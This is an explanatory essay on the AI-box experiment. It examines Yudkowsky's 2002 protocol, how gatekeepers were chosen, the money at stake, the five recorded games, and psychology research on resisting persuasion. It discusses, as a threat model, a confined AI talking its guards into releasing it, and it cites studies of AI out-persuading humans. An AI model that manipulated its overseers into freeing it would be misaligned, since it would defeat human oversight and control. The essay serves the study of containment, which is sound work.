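# Choosing Gatekeepers for AI-Box Experiments, and What the Results Can Show

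## The AI-box experiment and the gatekeeper's role

An AI-box experiment is a text conversation in which a confined artificial intelligence tries to persuade a human to release it. The AI is usually played by a person, called the AI player. The human who alone decides whether to release the AI is the gatekeeper, and that decision is the result of the test. The result is a release if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out, and a refusal if the gatekeeper keeps it in until time runs out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the experiment in 2002 to settle an argument over whether human guards could contain a machine far more intelligent than themselves. People disagree about who should serve as gatekeeper, because the same outcome can mean different things depending on who produced it.

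### Confinement and the objection to it

The idea of confining a powerful AI is older than the AI-box experiment. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited a version of it to Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology. Drexler expected superhuman machines and saw them as a threat, but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, you are locked in your house with a thin data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

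Yudkowsky's page on the experiment opens with a dialogue about whether an AI could persuade people to release it. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would talk the programmers into letting it out: "Humans are not secure." The first speaker still insists that a person can always say no, whatever the AI comes up with. Argument cannot settle the dispute, because nobody has observed the abilities the second speaker describes or tested the first speaker's confidence, so the second speaker proposes a trial.

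Persuasion is only one of the objections to boxing an AI. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the proposal as "quaint" because AI companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet. It also distinguishes two arguments against boxing. The first, and the only one a box experiment bears on, is that a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper. The second, more general argument is that an AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that any use of it brings the danger back. For example, if the AI may speak only to a woman named Alice, and she builds what it designs without fully understanding it, the AI can act on the world through her even though she never decided to free it.

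In 2002 a person had to play the AI because no machine could hold such a conversation, but AI systems now can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted people's agreement with British policy positions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Speed and volume of writing seem to account for much of the AI's lead. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters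 who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

Vinge's argument also rested on the AI's speed, an advantage that a person playing the AI lacks. In that respect, a game between two people understates what a machine could bring to the conversation. Participants in the survey experiments, however, were not told to hold out as a gatekeeper would be, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The results make the objection's premise that machines can persuade well by text more credible, but leave open how someone who had resolved beforehand to refuse would fare.

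### The 2002 protocol

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post of 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) suggested a protocol for later tests, drawing on two games he had played as the AI that year. Those games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum, but Yudkowsky reports that he voluntarily followed the AI player's half of the protocol in both.

The gatekeeper in the protocol is one person playing one character, who has both the sole power to free the AI and the right to do so. Yudkowsky concedes that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but the test does not simulate lax security unless the players agree to that in advance. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or make the AI argue before an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky leaves that arrangement to possible variants.

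Several rules keep the gatekeeper in the conversation. The players agree on a minimum time beforehand, and Yudkowsky advises the AI player to ask for at least two hours because typing is slow. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for that whole time and may not turn away from the screen and listen to music. The gatekeeper also may not arrange to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks to be let out, or stall with demands that nobody can simulate. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

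Within the conversation, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, logical or not, including simply refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper does not have to give a reason. If the two sides disagree about what the protocol means, the gatekeeper has the final say.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. The AI player also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or opens a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit. The AI player may promise anything inside the story but may not offer anything outside it, such as a payment after the game, or get a third party to do so.

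The only real stake the protocol permits is a small "handicap", which the AI player pays the gatekeeper if the AI stays in. It was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. In a footnote to the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky recalls a game with different terms, in which the gatekeeper would pay $20 for releasing the AI and receive nothing for refusing. The gatekeeper released it and paid. Both arrangements give the gatekeeper a financial reason to refuse, though few people would care much about the sum.

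By default, the protocol has the gatekeeper play someone "intimately familiar with the AI project" who knows at least as much as the player does about "Singularity theory", the body of ideas about runaway machine intelligence. A researcher who has read about AI risk for years therefore plays a guard with at least that knowledge, while a newcomer may play a guard who has never met the standard warnings. The AI player controls the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper tests a cure that the AI has supplied, or inspects its source code, the AI player decides what turns up. The gatekeeper is free to disregard all of it but cannot catch the AI out by investigating, so a refusal has to rest largely on what the gatekeeper brought to the experiment.

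Some of these rules plainly help the gatekeeper and others help the AI player. According to Yudkowsky, the two sides "are not attempting to play a fair game" but are trying to resolve a disputed question, and if one side has no chance, that also answers the question. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", despite the word "experiment". They are further limited because the players reveal only the outcome unless both consent to reveal more, and because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them.

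### Subject and instrument at once

The gatekeeper in an AI-box experiment is both the subject and the measuring instrument, because the AI player tries to persuade the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper's decision is the only measurement taken. In a drug trial the two are separate, so a laboratory can check the blood test without the patient. The gatekeeper's decision depends on both how persuasive the AI player is and how hard this gatekeeper is to persuade, and one game can't separate the two. A weak AI player with a pliable gatekeeper can produce exactly the same record as a brilliant one with a stubborn gatekeeper.

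The food industry has long used people as instruments. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), the international standard for choosing and training professional tasters, describes a tasting panel as a true "measuring instrument" whose results depend on its members, and it sorts assessors into naive, screened, trained and expert. Gatekeepers in an AI-box experiment are harder to calibrate and retest than tasters. A panel leader can give tasters samples of known composition and repeat a sample to check whether a taster gives the same answer. Nobody has a persuader of known strength to test gatekeepers against, and playing once changes how a gatekeeper approaches a second game.

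A closer parallel comes from the Turing test, in which a human interrogator chats with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports tests of the same AI systems with two pools of interrogators, paid online workers from the platform Prolific and undergraduates at one university. One system, a version of Meta's LLaMa instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, passed for the human in 64.7% of 139 games with the online workers and in 45.4% of 108 games with the students. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 without such instructions passed in 42.1% of games with the online workers and 27.7% with the students. Other conditions also differed between the pools. The students were comparing the machine with fellow students, whom they could quiz on slang and lunch spots, and the researchers had adapted the prompts slightly for each pool. Even so, a single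 figure for LLaMa's ability to pass as human would omit how much its results differed between the two pools.

Turing's original paper gave no details about who should judge or how to motivate them. In 1952 he added that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) followed this condition by recruiting from a university community without requiring any knowledge of AI. The condition is part of the test's definition, because fooling laypeople is different from fooling specialists. Similarly, a report that an AI got out of the box is incomplete unless it says who the gatekeeper was.

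### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who design experiments on people have standard terms for the ways a result can fail to support a conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes these terms from a framework by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell and adapts them to AI.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A gatekeeper might let the AI out because of boredom, or because a release would publicize the dangers of AI. The experiment would then be measuring boredom or campaigning zeal, even though the recorded result is a release. The protocol requires the release to be voluntary, which guards against verbal tricks but not against releases made for these motives.

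Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that a particular factor caused a difference in results. If gatekeepers playing for $10 release the AI more often than gatekeepers playing for $1,000, the larger sum may have made gatekeepers more determined to refuse. It may also have attracted a different sort of person, or led the AI player to prepare differently. Assigning gatekeepers to the two sums at random would deal with differences between the people, and using a fixed script or a fixed AI system would help with differences in preparation.

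External validity is whether a result holds for other people and settings. A hobbyist who refuses for two hours in a chat with another hobbyist may be a poor guide to how an employee would behave when guarding a real system every working day for a year. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous AI properties, including persuasion, and found none with high external validity. They suggest that responsible research may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. The box experiment is an extreme case, since a faithful version would put a dangerous AI in front of a guard who could really let it out.

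### Three claims that a test might address

How much each kind of validity matters depends on what the test is meant to establish, and people arguing about box experiments often switch between three different claims.

The most modest claim is that an AI can persuade some guard, which is close to what the speakers in Yudkowsky's dialogue were disputing. A single genuine release is strong evidence for it, because once a person playing the AI has persuaded one committed gatekeeper, a sceptic can no longer hold that this never happens. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on construct validity, meaning whether the gatekeeper was really trying to hold out and really had a change of mind. Refusals, however many, do not refute the claim, because the next gatekeeper might give way or the next AI player might be better.

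Claims about how often gatekeepers give way concern a release rate, the share of gatekeepers in a defined group who release the AI under stated conditions. To estimate this rate, an experimenter must know how the gatekeepers came to take part and must count every game, including refusals. A handful of games with volunteers is not enough to estimate the rate, even if the AI player wins them all. Comparing two rates, such as those of trained and untrained gatekeepers, also requires internal validity.

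The most demanding claim is that a given arrangement is safe, and a low release rate does not establish it. If a guard had a 1% chance of giving way in each of a hundred independent conversations, the chance of at least one release would be about 63%. The arrangement also has to block every exit that the protocol deliberately leaves out: the janitor with the cellphone, the limited internet connection, and Alice building a machine she does not understand. Under the 2002 rules, a gatekeeper could accept a disastrous blueprint in every game and still be recorded as never having released the AI.

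## Gatekeepers who are sure they cannot be persuaded

The first two gatekeepers had both said beforehand that they did not expect anything an AI typed to change their minds. Yudkowsky then accepted only gatekeepers who said this and supported boxing. Selecting participants for their opinions would spoil most experiments, but it made sense here because Yudkowsky wanted to test that opinion.

### The case for testing confident advocates

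The defender of boxing in Yudkowsky's dialogue insists, "I can always just say no." This claim covers every message an AI could send, including messages nobody has thought of. Someone who makes the claim and then lets the AI out has provided a counterexample.

The release of an AI is stronger evidence against boxing when the gatekeeper was sure they could not be persuaded. If the gatekeeper had always doubted their own resistance, an advocate of boxing can answer that doubters make poor guards. That answer fails when the gatekeeper was just as confident as the advocate. Other advocates then have to explain why their certainty is more reliable than the gatekeeper's was.

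Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list where Yudkowsky had announced the protocol, called it "ridiculous" and asked what such experiments would prove. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that various people had proposed building an AI and keeping it confined until it convinced them it was friendly. When he objected that the AI could manipulate the people around it, they said they could not imagine anything that would convince them against their will. He wrote that "the point of the AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong."

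These gatekeepers infer "it can't happen" from "I can't imagine it", and Yudkowsky has criticized that inference directly. In a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he argued that people who can think of no argument that would convince them have only searched for one and not found it yet. He developed the point in a podcast conversation, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018); MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute. A tic-tac-toe player can list every possible move and so be certain what cannot happen, but nobody can do this for a human mind. Yudkowsky compared the gatekeeper to someone in the Middle Ages who is shown the design of a modern air conditioner and does not recognize it as a way to cool a room, because it depends on physical laws they have never heard of.

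The gatekeeper claims that a superhuman AI could not persuade them to release it. Releasing a human player counts against that claim, because if a person can persuade the gatekeeper by text, a machine that is better at persuasion presumably can too.

Secrecy also serves this purpose. When another list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, saying he did not want people to read them and conclude that they would not have been convinced. An advocate who read a transcript could retreat from "nothing could persuade me" to "that wouldn't have persuaded me". But without the transcript, outsiders cannot check why the gatekeeper gave way.

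A counterexample supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky sometimes wanted. Colin Hales objected on the list that an AI able to argue its way past its jailer would never have been in the bottle. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He said a clear demonstration that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box" would make all such proposals moot. That is also a universal claim, and much harder to establish. Two people released the AI, but others might be able to keep it in.

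### The games of March and July 2002

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in the first game, in March 2002, and would receive $10 if he kept the AI in. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine ANY possible combination of words" that would make him go against something he had strongly resolved to believe. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky instead recalled him saying that he could always turn the AI off, or simply not let it out. Russell released the AI and, according to MIRI's transcript, announced this in a cryptographically signed email, which lets readers check that the message came from him.

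Of the two versions of Russell's position, "I can always not let it out" is the stronger, because it leaves no room for doubt, while finding something hard to imagine leaves some. The speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue goes further and says there is "no chance" of being persuaded, but Yudkowsky introduced that exchange as a familiar kind of conversation, so it can't be treated as Russell's own words. How directly Russell's decision to let the AI out refutes the universal claim depends on which version is closer to what he said.

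David McFadzean, who ran the mailing list, played in July for $20. He knew that Russell had let the AI out, but according to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he said that this "doesn't constitute a proof" and that he was still convinced nothing Yudkowsky could say would make him do the same. When Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman AI could persuade him, McFadzean thought about it seriously and replied that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would. He too let the AI out, and he sent a signed message.

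McFadzean fits the policy better than Russell does. He had considered the human player and the superhuman AI separately, and had ruled out being persuaded by either. Unlike Russell, he also knew that someone had already given way. But his reaction to the first game shows that one counterexample may barely reduce other people's confidence. "I can always just say no" is a claim about the speaker, so strictly, Russell's decision to release the AI refuted it only for Russell. McFadzean could still believe that he was different.

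The length of the second game complicates the result. When a list member was amazed that two hours of conversation could overturn a firm commitment, Yudkowsky corrected him: "I did not actually convince David McFadzean in two hours." He thought the game had run about four hours in total. Two hours was the minimum, and the AI player could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing.

McFadzean could therefore have stopped at the two-hour mark and collected his $20. An experimenter who ended every game at two hours would have recorded a refusal. His confidence may have worked against him, because someone who is certain of refusing has little reason to fear another two hours of talk. Nothing public shows whether that is why he stayed. Whatever his reason, the AI got out partly because he chose to keep listening, and a real guard might have orders to end the conversation on time.

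Wiik had raised a different worry about these results, that the person playing the AI might lie and "the first lie could be agreement to the protocol." Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say over the rules and has to send the message announcing a release. An AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent "shows something in itself".

The signed message guards against an AI player who cheats alone, but not against two players who privately agree to something the rules forbid, such as a payment, because outsiders would see the same message either way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, but the signature shows only who announced the release, not what led to it.

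### Whom the policy excludes

In an online discussion of the experiment, one would-be gatekeeper expected a superhuman AI to get out easily, but was confident that no human player, including Yudkowsky, could do it. They were willing to play, but feared that their opinion of superhuman AI disqualified them.

Under Yudkowsky's policy, it mattered that the volunteer already accepted his conclusion about superhuman AI. Persuading this volunteer to release the AI would have been as impressive as persuading Russell or McFadzean, and it would have refuted the volunteer's claim about human players. But it would not have refuted anything that an advocate of boxing believed, and it could not have changed the volunteer's mind about the question Yudkowsky was trying to settle.

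The policy also excludes people who have no settled view, people who favour boxing but admit that they might give way, and researchers who worry about AI manipulation. These groups probably include many of the people a company would consider as guards. A company might well prefer a guard who took the risk of persuasion seriously. Even if Yudkowsky had played a hundred games under his policy, the results would have shown how often confident advocates of boxing release the AI, and a company could not assume that its own guards would behave the same way.

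Yudkowsky himself broke the policy. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three later games, played for thousands of dollars, against people who did not seem "sincerely convinced" that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them. He thought they were just curious, and says the money tempted him. By the reasoning behind the policy, releases in those games would count for less as counterexamples, because the gatekeepers had never firmly held the claim that a release was meant to refute.

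### Finney's objection

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, was the list member who marvelled at the two-hour conversion. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) called the games fascinating and praised Yudkowsky's persuasive skills, but wondered whether the gatekeepers "were really that committed to their positions". They had said they were, but nobody knew what consequences they imagined would follow from changing their minds. Finney also asked, "just why did they want to keep the AI in the box?"

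The objection draws a distinction that Yudkowsky's policy does not, between being certain that nobody could persuade you to release the AI and wanting it to stay in the box. A gatekeeper might be certain without caring much about the outcome. Suppose one gatekeeper believes that a released AI would kill everyone, while another thinks boxing is a sensible precaution but sees no great harm in ending a game with a release. Both could truthfully say that they can't imagine being persuaded, but the first would resist much harder.

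This is central to the argument from counterexample, because the defender of boxing in Yudkowsky's dialogue doubts that an AI could make him let it out "if I didn't want to". A release by someone who had little wish to keep the AI in does not refute that claim. The policy required gatekeepers to advocate boxing as a strategy, which is some evidence that they wished to keep the AI in. But a person can support boxing real AIs and still care very little whether a pretend one gets out.

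Finney proposed a public conversation with the gatekeeper before the test. Third parties would ask about the gatekeeper's motives and suggest further reasons to keep the AI in, and everyone could read the transcript. A change of mind would be more impressive if readers could see how firmly the gatekeeper had been convinced. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it the next time he set up the experiment. He added the proposal to his page on the protocol.

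In his account of the three later games, he says he checked whether the gatekeepers could afford to lose their money, but he describes no public interview. The check protected them from financial harm but did not establish why they wanted the AI kept in.

An interview would have put the gatekeeper's reasons in writing before the result was known, so that neither side could reinterpret them afterwards. It would also have changed the test, because people who have defended a position in public may hold on to it more stubbornly, and the AI player could read the transcript and prepare for that particular gatekeeper. Neither effect is a serious problem for someone looking for a single convincing counterexample, but both matter when comparing release rates, because gatekeepers who gave interviews would differ from those who did not.

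Even a thorough interview yields only statements. It could reveal that a gatekeeper had no reasons or muddled ones, but an articulate person with a weak commitment might still do well. Finney's remedy makes declared commitment more informative, but it does not directly measure how hard someone will resist.

### Whether confidence predicts resistance

The argument from counterexample works as long as the gatekeepers claimed they could not be persuaded, even if they were not unusually hard to persuade. But many people also conclude from the 2002 games that less confident people would surely give way, since gatekeepers this sure of themselves did. That follows only if more confident people are harder to persuade.

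People generally seem to think they are less vulnerable than others. *Inoculation hesitancy* (2024) reports a study in which about 150 participants rated themselves and the average person on seven-point scales. They rated their own exposure to misinformation at 4.32 and the average person's at 4.95. They rated their own concern about it at 5.51 and the average person's at 4.25. The largest gap was in the ability to detect it. Most people cannot be much better than the typical person, so some of this confidence is probably misplaced. The study does not show that the most confident people are the easiest to fool, and any one of them might be right.

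Research on deceptive persuasion comes closer to the gatekeeper's situation. Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested ways to make people more resistant to deceptive appeals. In one of their studies, participants were most resistant after a procedure that dispelled their belief that such appeals could not work on them. They concluded that attempts to build resistance succeed to the extent that people perceive both that the source is trying to manipulate them unduly and that they are personally vulnerable to such manipulation.

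A gatekeeper in an AI-box experiment knows that the AI player is trying to persuade them, but Yudkowsky's policy selects people who deny that they can be persuaded. If the finding applies to these experiments, the people he tested may have been easier to persuade than some of those he turned away. This is a conjecture, because a conversation lasting several hours with a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse is very different from the appeals that psychologists usually study.

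Other experiments suggest that confidence does help people hold out. In *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* (2021), confederates, people secretly working with the experimenters, challenged participants. More than 75% of the participants who had been highly confident from the start were unmoved in the last session. Those whose high confidence had built up gradually responded in more varied ways, and the researchers suggest that people stay more flexible when their confidence comes from others. In two experiments on how people revise their estimates, *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) found that other people's confidence had the most influence on participants who were unsure of their own answers.

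Self-image could plausibly explain such a pattern. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), which examines how students respond when a robot presents an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, suggests that people who see themselves as competent want to act consistently with that self-image, and may re-examine and defend their reasoning when challenged. A gatekeeper who has told a mailing list that nothing could change his mind has a similar image to protect, and would be embarrassed to release the AI.

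The pattern does not hold everywhere. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias* reports a randomized study in which a representative German sample read blog posts about antidepressants and psychotherapy. The researchers expected the reading to strengthen confident people's existing attitudes. Instead, it strengthened the attitudes of people with low confidence, and only when the sources were highly credible. They suggest that credible opposing information felt threatening to people who were already unsure. An anxious gatekeeper who resists harder when the AI player makes a good point would fit that description, although choosing blog posts is very different from facing a determined opponent.

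Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "confidence". In the studies of conformity and estimation, participants were confident that an answer was correct, while Sagarin and colleagues studied people's confidence that an appeal could not work on them. A gatekeeper can be sure that releasing the AI would be a mistake and still worry about being manipulated into it. Such a gatekeeper looks more promising than those Yudkowsky's policy selects, because they have both a firm belief and a sense of vulnerability. The policy excludes them by requiring gatekeepers to say they can't imagine being persuaded.

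Recent work with AI persuaders gives further reason to doubt what people report about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model going through training. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasive AI and improved their AI literacy, or understanding of how such systems work. But neither their self-reported literacy nor their trust in AI accounted for the drop in persuasion, so the questionnaires did not measure whatever had changed in how they responded.

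Asking prospective gatekeepers how they think may be more useful than asking how firmly they expect to resist. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people's scores on several personality scales with how far their views shifted after they talked to an AI adviser. The clearest relationship was with a low need for cognition, meaning a preference for tasks that require little thought. The researchers chose the questions for each conversation partly by how confident participants had been in their answers, so the experiments provide weak evidence about how confidence relates to resistance.

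Confidence may also mean more once it has been tested. *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* describes experiments in which people became more certain of their attitudes after resisting an attempt to change them, but only when they believed the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. Their increased certainty also affected their resistance to later attacks. Judging by Yudkowsky's accounts, Russell and McFadzean based their certainty on arguments they could imagine and had not yet held out against a capable opponent.

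To find out whether gatekeepers' confidence affects the outcome, an experimenter would have to ask every volunteer how sure they were that they could not be persuaded, admit both the certain and the doubtful, and compare how often each group released the AI. Yudkowsky's policy of admitting only the certain rules out this comparison. The three later gatekeepers were less convinced, but they cannot serve as the doubtful group because they also played for far more money.

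## Gatekeepers with something real to lose

Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers would have earned $10 and $20 by refusing. Someone who guarded a dangerous AI for a living would have a career to lose, and perhaps their life. Some people who followed the experiment concluded that the gatekeeper's opinions about boxing matter less than whether the gatekeeper has a reason outside the game to refuse. Without such a reason, a release may show only that someone didn't mind losing a game. A refusal isn't much better evidence, because a gatekeeper who doesn't care can keep typing "no" without considering anything the AI player writes.

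People disagree about how much money gives a gatekeeper a reason to refuse. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes readers of the Something Awful forums who could not understand why anybody would release the AI if they could gain even $10 by refusing. Others think gatekeepers need far more to lose.

### Outside stakes and in-story stakes

Outside stakes are real consequences for the gatekeeper, such as losing money or reputation. In-story stakes, such as the deaths a released AI would cause, exist only in the scenario. A typical AI-box game has enormous in-story stakes and tiny outside ones.

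People easily confuse what the gatekeeper's character has at stake with what the player does. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk who released the AI in the third of Yudkowsky's games, later wrote that he had tried not to care about the money. Another participant in the discussion accused him of not taking the game seriously, since his character was guarding a potentially dangerous AI and so had a great deal at stake. Someone else replied that high stakes for the character don't give the player anything more to lose.

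Economists have long argued about whether imagined stakes can substitute for real ones. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. They quote Vernon Smith's warning that values created by role-playing are "likely to be weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", such as the effort of making decisions. Smith had watched experimental markets in which prices failed to settle unless the traders earned real money. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that money may have mattered there because the traders repeated the same task many times and got bored. They did not think anyone had shown as firmly that real money matters in other tasks.

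After two hours of typing, a gatekeeper may well be tired, and only imaginary people die if the gatekeeper releases the AI. Smith's warning gives a reason to doubt some people's view that a gatekeeper who is absorbed enough in the story doesn't need outside stakes.

### Three games for thousands of dollars

After the first two games, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars. By his account, a typical offer was "I'll pay you $5000 if you can convince me to let you out". He has not published the exact sum for each game, but Shulman thought the stakes were more than a hundred times larger than before. The gatekeepers' names appear in a list of the games from an online discussion.

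| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | $10, from the AI player on refusal | Release |
| 2 | David McFadzean | $20, from the AI player on refusal | Release |
| 3 | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper on release | Release |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper on release | Refusal |
| 5 | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper on release | Refusal |

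After the second refusal, Yudkowsky stopped playing. He wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

Russell stood to gain $10 by refusing to release the AI, while Wallace stood to lose thousands of dollars by releasing it, so their stakes differed in kind as well as size. People may try harder to avoid a loss than to win the same amount. Camerer and Hogarth could not tell whether this holds in experiments like those they reviewed, because university ethics committees strongly object to studies in which participants lose money.

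The new terms also raised the stakes for Yudkowsky, who played the AI. In the first two games he could only lose $10 or $20, but in the later ones he could win thousands. Pressure like this sometimes makes people perform worse. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of professional basketball players, who sink fewer free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. If the prize made Yudkowsky play worse, even gatekeepers who cared little about their own money might have refused to let the AI out. His success in the third game is evidence against this, though he had not yet lost a game then and may have felt less pressure.

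Yudkowsky's departure from his policy of testing only confident advocates may also have weakened the stakes, because someone who offers $5,000 out of curiosity may think of it as the price of taking part. By checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose, he ruled out the people to whom the money would have mattered most. He later wrote that people who had not asked to play would presumably be much less willing to lose the money than people who had proposed the bet.

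### Shulman's account

Shulman wrote that he went into his game "with an intention of being indifferent to the stakes" because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He predicted that Yudkowsky would lose to anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out, whether money or status. He thought that winning their game had made Yudkowsky overconfident, which led Yudkowsky to accept the next two challenges and lose. He also suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had cared more about the money than he did.

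Yudkowsky agreed that games with higher stakes were hard. But he said that if someone offered him enough money to play again, he would give himself a decent chance in a version he had not played, against a gatekeeper who believed they could contain a superhuman AI. Shulman expected him to do badly. A few such games would have helped show who was right, but by then Yudkowsky had stopped playing for high stakes.

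Shulman's account suggests that the size of the bet is a poor guide to what a gatekeeper feels. If he really was indifferent, the third game resembled the first two despite the thousands of dollars at stake. This would explain why Yudkowsky won that game and lost the next two.

But Shulman described his motive after everyone knew the result, and someone who has lost a game has an obvious reason to remember not trying very hard to win. Nothing in particular suggests that he misremembered, but no public record from before the game confirms what he intended. What he said about Wallace and D. Alex was only a suspicion, and neither of them published a statement before playing about how much the money mattered to them.

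Shulman's explanation is also hard to refute. If Yudkowsky had persuaded another gatekeeper who was playing for thousands of dollars, a defender could have said that this gatekeeper did not really care either. To test the explanation, someone would have to record each gatekeeper's motives before the game, as Hal Finney's proposed interview would have done.

After his own game, Shulman still supported boxing where it made sense. He took this as evidence that Yudkowsky had no general argument against boxing that convinced everyone. Some people suspected Yudkowsky of arranging his wins in advance, and Shulman asked them why someone relying on collusion would have gone through with two games that he lost. His point is a good reason to think Yudkowsky expected to win the later games honestly. It is weaker evidence about the earlier ones, and it does not show how hard any of the gatekeepers tried.

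### Counting the five games

The gatekeepers released the AI in both low-stakes games and in one of the three high-stakes games. If the money made no difference and the three releases fell among the five games by chance, there would be ten equally likely sets of games that could end in release. Three of those sets include both low-stakes games, so the probability of a pattern at least this favourable to the stakes view is p = 0.3 in a one-sided exact test.

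Shulman's account produces a stronger pattern. If he, like Russell and McFadzean, had no serious outside motive, then all three unmotivated gatekeepers released the AI and both motivated ones refused. Only one of the ten arrangements looks like this, so p = 0.1. Researchers commonly require a value below 0.05, which even a perfect split can't reach with fewer than seven games.

The order of the games explains the results as well as motivation does. The three releases came first and the two refusals came last, so splitting the games into early and late gives the same table and the same p = 0.1. Yudkowsky may have been tired or discouraged, especially in the last game. Later gatekeepers also had longer to think about how to resist, and each game involved a different person. The counts cannot distinguish any of these explanations from motivation.

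The result also depends on what counts as a motive. Shulman counted status as a motive, and said he would bet against Yudkowsky when the gatekeeper was eager to report a win for credit on the internet. Russell and McFadzean had both said in advance that they did not expect to give way, and McFadzean ran the mailing list that was following the experiment. If they had a reputation to protect, every gatekeeper except Shulman had an outside motive, and two of those four still released the AI. The chance that a gatekeeper picked at random would be among the three who released the AI is 3 in 5, so the p-value rises to 0.6.

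Two refusals are also weak evidence against future releases. If Yudkowsky could persuade half of all highly motivated gatekeepers, he would still lose to two in a row a quarter of the time. Shulman's prediction that Yudkowsky couldn't persuade any of them may be right, but these results are far from enough to establish it.

Later games fit the same pattern but add little evidence. In 2013 an AI player who writes as Tuxedage chose two gatekeepers by accepting the highest bids, and lost to both. One, Alexei, paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if he had released the AI. The winnings were to go to MIRI, which would have softened the loss for anyone who supported its work. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by contrast, the gatekeeper describes releasing the AI in a game with no money at stake. These games had different AI players, and people have published accounts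 of many other games, so adding a few convenient ones to Yudkowsky's five would not give a fair count.

A proper comparison would take far more games. If higher stakes reduced the release rate from two-thirds to one-third, an experimenter would need roughly 35 gatekeepers at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The experimenter would also have to assign the stakes at random, because people who volunteer to risk $5,000 are unlikely to resemble those who volunteer to win $10.

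### What money does to judgement

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments of this kind on other tasks. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, money most often had no effect on average performance, although it often made results less variable, probably by reducing careless answers. When payment did matter, the change came more often from introducing a small payment than from increasing one. If gatekeepers behaved the same way, raising the stakes from $20 to $5,000 would make little difference. However, Camerer and Hogarth did not select their studies systematically, and they invited readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

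Much depends on which of these tasks most resembles guarding an AI. In one study they describe, Baker and Kirsch had female students hold their hands in cold water. Paying some of them $2 for lasting four minutes and $1 for each further minute made them endure the pain for longer. Refusing for two hours may be more like keeping a hand in cold water than like solving a puzzle, because the gatekeeper knows the winning answer from the start and only has to keep giving it.

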